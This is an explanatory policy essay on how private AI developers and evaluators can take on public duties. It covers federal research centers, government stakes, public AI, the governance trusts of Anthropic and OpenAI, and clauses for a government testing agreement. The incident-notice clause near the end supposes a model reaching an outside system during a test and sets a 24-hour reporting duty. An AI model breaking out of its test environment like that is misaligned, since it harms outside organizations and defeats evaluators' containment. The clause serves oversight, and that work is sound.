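An agreement lasts at most five years, and the agency can renew it only after a review. *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2023), by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several of the centers, describes the limits as what a center accepts in exchange for its access. Because these duties are planned, a center that follows its agreement is a quasi-public firm that did not drift into the role. *FAR Part 35* (2025), part of a recent overhaul of the procurement rules, keeps separate sections on sponsoring, reviewing and ending these centers.

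The reviews seldom end a relationship. The RAND Corporation has run an Air Force center since 1946, and Battelle has operated the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. Long relationships may reflect good work, but agencies do not always check for alternatives. In 2009 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not looked for other possible operators of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, although the rules required it to.

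The centers' work also spreads beyond its original purpose, which Gallo discusses as "mission creep". Congress has tried to contain this at the Defense Department. Every year since 1993 it has forbidden the department to set up new centers, and it caps the staff time that existing ones can spend on the department's work. Defense officials told congressional auditors that the cap forced them to postpone work they needed. The cap does not apply to work for other agencies, so it limits a center's size more effectively than the range of its work.

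Accidents have increased pressure on the Energy Department's laboratories. In 2004 Los Alamos closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. In 2013 three think tanks complained that the department was checking decisions that laboratory managers should make, and argued that one laboratory's mistakes should not lead to new rules for all the laboratories. The laboratories' duties evidently grew despite a detailed agreement.

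The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a center for AI that would evaluate models and help write standards. A pilot with a few dozen researchers might cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A full version could resemble the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Under the proposal, an expanded CAISI would oversee the center. Without that expansion, CAISI would supervise a full-size center with 13 times its own $10 million budget. Recent centers took 12 to 18 months to set up, and several new generations of models could appear in that time.

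An existing evaluator might not want to become such a center, because the ban on conflicts of interest would probably force it to give up paid work for developers. A government sponsor can open its own files to a center, but it would still need a developer's consent or a new law to get an unreleased model.

### A utility, a government stake or public AI?

| Form | Owner | Source of the duties | What tends to make them grow |
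|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research center | Private operator, mostly with facilities the government owns or pays for | Agreement renewed every five years or sooner | New tasks and clients, and accidents |
| Regulated utility | Private shareholders | Statute and a regulator's orders | Customers with no alternative |
| Government shareholding | Private shareholders and the state | Terms of the share purchase, if it has any | Informal pressure from officials |
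| Public AI | A public body | Public law | Demands from voters and users |

Regulating a firm as a utility makes sense when everyone needs its service and only that firm can provide it. This is not yet true of AI models or AI testing.

A government stake has attracted more political interest. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested giving American public funds 5 percent of each leading AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half. When TIME asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The likely model is the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which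 did not include a board seat.

The main argument for a government stake is that the public would share in the profits. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI must become at the tasks it automates before the public's share of the income could fund payments worth 11 percent of US national income. If the public captures about 15 percent of AI income, productivity must reach 5.6 times its baseline. Raising the share to 33 percent lowers the requirement to 3.2 times. By the same formula, full nationalization would lower it to about 1.5 times, so moderate capture achieves most of the reduction. The government can also capture income through taxes, without owning a stake.

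Giving the government a stake in a company is a poor way to create safety duties, because the company could hand over 5 percent of its shares and owe the public no more disclosure than before. The government would also lose money whenever it imposed an expensive rule. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, citing Reuters, puts Anthropic's expected value at its share sale at $1.5 trillion. A 5 percent stake would be worth $75 billion, and a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Treasury $7.5 billion, or 750 times CAISI's annual budget. In the 1690s, members of Parliament who held East India Company shares had a similar reason to leave the Company alone.

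The Competitive Enterprise Institute adds that a company will try to please a shareholder who is also its regulator, even if that shareholder has no vote on the board. A government stake could therefore enlarge a firm's duties informally, without Congress or other shareholders seeing it. This fear is reasonable, but the article relies mainly on the example of the East India Company and does not show that officials have used the Intel stake this way.

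The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed putting 5 percent of its shares into a fund for charitable gifts, if shareholders approve. Anthropic would own the fund, so the public would gain money but no control.

Under full public provision, a public body supplies the models. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, call this "public AI" and argue that building and running AI teaches governments things they cannot learn from regulating it. A public model would also give an agency a fallback if a private developer withdrew. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that people will ignore a public model that is much worse than private ones, and that the state may be liable for harm the model causes. Cost is a bigger obstacle now than when they wrote. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami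 (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic alone has $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases.

Some versions of public AI would use models built by private companies. An agency that used them would again depend on a supplier, raising again the question of what the supplier owes the public.

### Can a company bind itself to public duties?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted rules meant to put a public purpose ahead of profit. Each operates as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue if the directors get the balance wrong, and judges generally defer to the board. Any company can choose this form, so on its own it creates no public obligation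 in the sense used here.

Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. After Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to register shares for public sale, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explained that the trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, while the seven founders together have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* added that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

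The trust is less secure than this suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Few people have a reason to enforce it, either. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and certain large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might well sue trustees who damaged the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let it profit from an unsafe product.

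State attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's rules because the company began as a charity, and they supervise charities. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise more money. Three Nobel laureates and others signed a public letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block an early plan that would have moved control from the nonprofit to the business. Under the plan that went ahead, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the power to appoint the whole board of the business. California's attorney general has continuing oversight under a written agreement. Delaware's attorney general obtained a term requiring directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security.

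These terms resemble the Bank of England's charter bargains, since the company accepted duties in return for a permission it wanted from the state. They are planned obligations that a public official can enforce. But the board still has the main say in what the mission requires, and the restructuring also removed the old limits on investors' profits.

A company can easily change a rule that no outsider enforces, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Since 2023 its safety policy had committed it to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had a serious argument that a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one move ahead. But officials who had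 relied on the pledge had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

### The "amoral drift" argument and the best reply

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter, predicts that such commitments will keep weakening. It draws on an argument by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, in which a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by doing something harmful. Suppose a shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent the harm but has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of affecting the outcome. Refusing the offer is then worth $1 to that shareholder, who will sell for any larger gain. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins, so directors who want to keep control adopt the harmful strategy first.

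OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders, but the chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong groups. Both gave shares to employees and large technology suppliers, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

The chapter's main evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Employees threatened to resign, Microsoft promised them all jobs, and Altman returned within days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. Many of the employees had valuable shares, and Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers. The board had full legal control but could not use it. The chapter describes its explanation as partly speculative, and employees may also have backed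 Altman out of loyalty or because they thought the board had acted badly.

Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that independent trustees usually know less about the product than the people who build it, so even well-meaning trustees can miss a danger. He also doubts that capping investors' profits helps, since a technology company may invest to get early access to a model and care little about the financial return.

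The best reply comes from Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, two scholars of corporate law. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they argue that a company's structure affects which decisions its leaders can justify. OpenAI's foundation spends money on health and other causes, so its directors can defend a controversial contract as a way to fund those causes. Anthropic's trust exists only to govern, so the company has to defend the same contract as consistent with safe AI. On this view, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is what one would expect from its structure.

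Anthropic's refusal is evidence against the strongest form of the "amoral drift" argument, because it put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. Staff at OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, so employees of AI companies do not always push for profit. But Eldar and Ørberg compare only two companies in one dispute. The founders who designed Anthropic's trust also led the company when it refused, and they might have refused under any structure.

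Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped the pause pledge, took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. That week, the company kept two costly limits on military use but gave up a costly limit on its own development. Its structure was the same for both decisions, so structure alone cannot explain them. Competition may explain the difference, since Anthropic lost some customers by refusing the Pentagon but could have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing. A pause would now be even more expensive, because Anthropic would still owe much of the cost of its computing leases while new models were delayed.

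The chapter suggests tying employees' pay to safety, or borrowing money that the company does not have to repay if it meets its safety goals. It notes that safety is hard to measure, that some harms take longer to appear than employees will wait to be paid, and that few lenders would accept such terms. It concludes that people who believe AI is dangerous should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements. Self-imposed rules can still provide useful wording for contracts and laws that others can enforce.

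### Six clauses of a testing agreement

Suppose a government institute hires a private evaluator to test AI models. The table shows six clauses from a vague first draft and a possible rewrite of each. The numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | First draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The evaluator will test advanced AI models and provide related support. | The evaluator will test the listed models for cyber and biological risks. It may decline to investigate incidents. If it agrees, the institute pays a daily rate fixed in advance. |
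| Term | The agreement continues until either side ends it. | The agreement lasts three years. The institute invites new bids 18 months before it ends. |
| Incident notice | The evaluator will promptly report serious incidents. | If a model reaches an outside system during a test, the evaluator tells the institute and the affected organization within 24 hours of finding out. |
| Publication | The parties may publish results by agreement. | The evaluator publishes a summary within 90 days. The institute may remove only details that would help someone cause serious harm, and a named reviewer settles disputes within 14 days. |
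| Other clients | The evaluator will avoid conflicts of interest. | The evaluator lists its clients publicly. No developer may provide more than 15 percent of its income. |
| Exit | Either side may leave on 30 days' notice. | Either side may leave on six months' notice. The evaluator finishes tests under way and leaves the institute a working copy of the tests and records, which the institute may use but not sell. |

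*Scope.* After an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, officials could claim that "related support" includes an investigation. The revised wording rules out that claim, and the right to decline makes it harder for one investigation to become a standing duty. Someone who wants evaluators to have more obligations would make investigations compulsory and still pay for them. The revised wording could lead to a different dispute if a new risk is neither cyber nor biological.

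An agreement with no end date encourages the evaluator to expect permanent work and the institute to keep adding to that work. A three-year term gives the evaluator time to recover a $6 million investment at $5 million a year, and 18 months matches the length of the Energy Department's competitions. A dispute is likely over whether a competitor that wins the work may use the first evaluator's tests. An evaluator that expects to lose may also stop improving its tests in its last year.

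*Incident notice.* Under the original wording, the parties could argue for days about what "promptly" and "serious" mean while the affected organization knew nothing. The revised clause sets a deadline and names who must be told. But it cannot override a confidentiality clause in the evaluator's separate contract with a developer, so the developer's contract needs the same exception for incident notices. Fast notice will also produce some false alarms, and a developer may blame the evaluator for the damage to its reputation.

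Under the first draft, either side can block publication of an embarrassing result by withholding agreement. The rewrite lets the institute remove dangerous details but not unfavorable results, much like the redaction rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Any dispute over which details are dangerous goes to someone who can decide it quickly. Developers who take part voluntarily may offer fewer models in response.

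*Other clients.* Accenture's business with Anthropic showed that people disagree about what counts as a conflict, and a percentage limit on income is easier to check than a rule to "avoid" conflicts. Suppose the institute pays an evaluator $5 million a year and the evaluator has two developers as clients. It can accept about $1.07 million from each, which is 15 percent of its total income of $7.14 million. The institute then provides 70 percent of that income, so the evaluator will find it hard to refuse the institute's informal requests. The limit protects the evaluator from developers but leaves it more exposed to drift. The evaluator could balance its income by working for other governments, which the rewrite allows.

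*Exit.* With 30 days' notice, an evaluator could threaten to leave during an emergency and demand a higher price. The rewrite gives the institute six months' notice and a working copy of the tests, which makes the threat much weaker and gives officials less reason to impose an indefinite duty to continue the service. The evaluator still owns the tests. The two sides may disagree about whether the copy must include improvements that other clients paid for, and developers may worry that a second copy is easier to steal.
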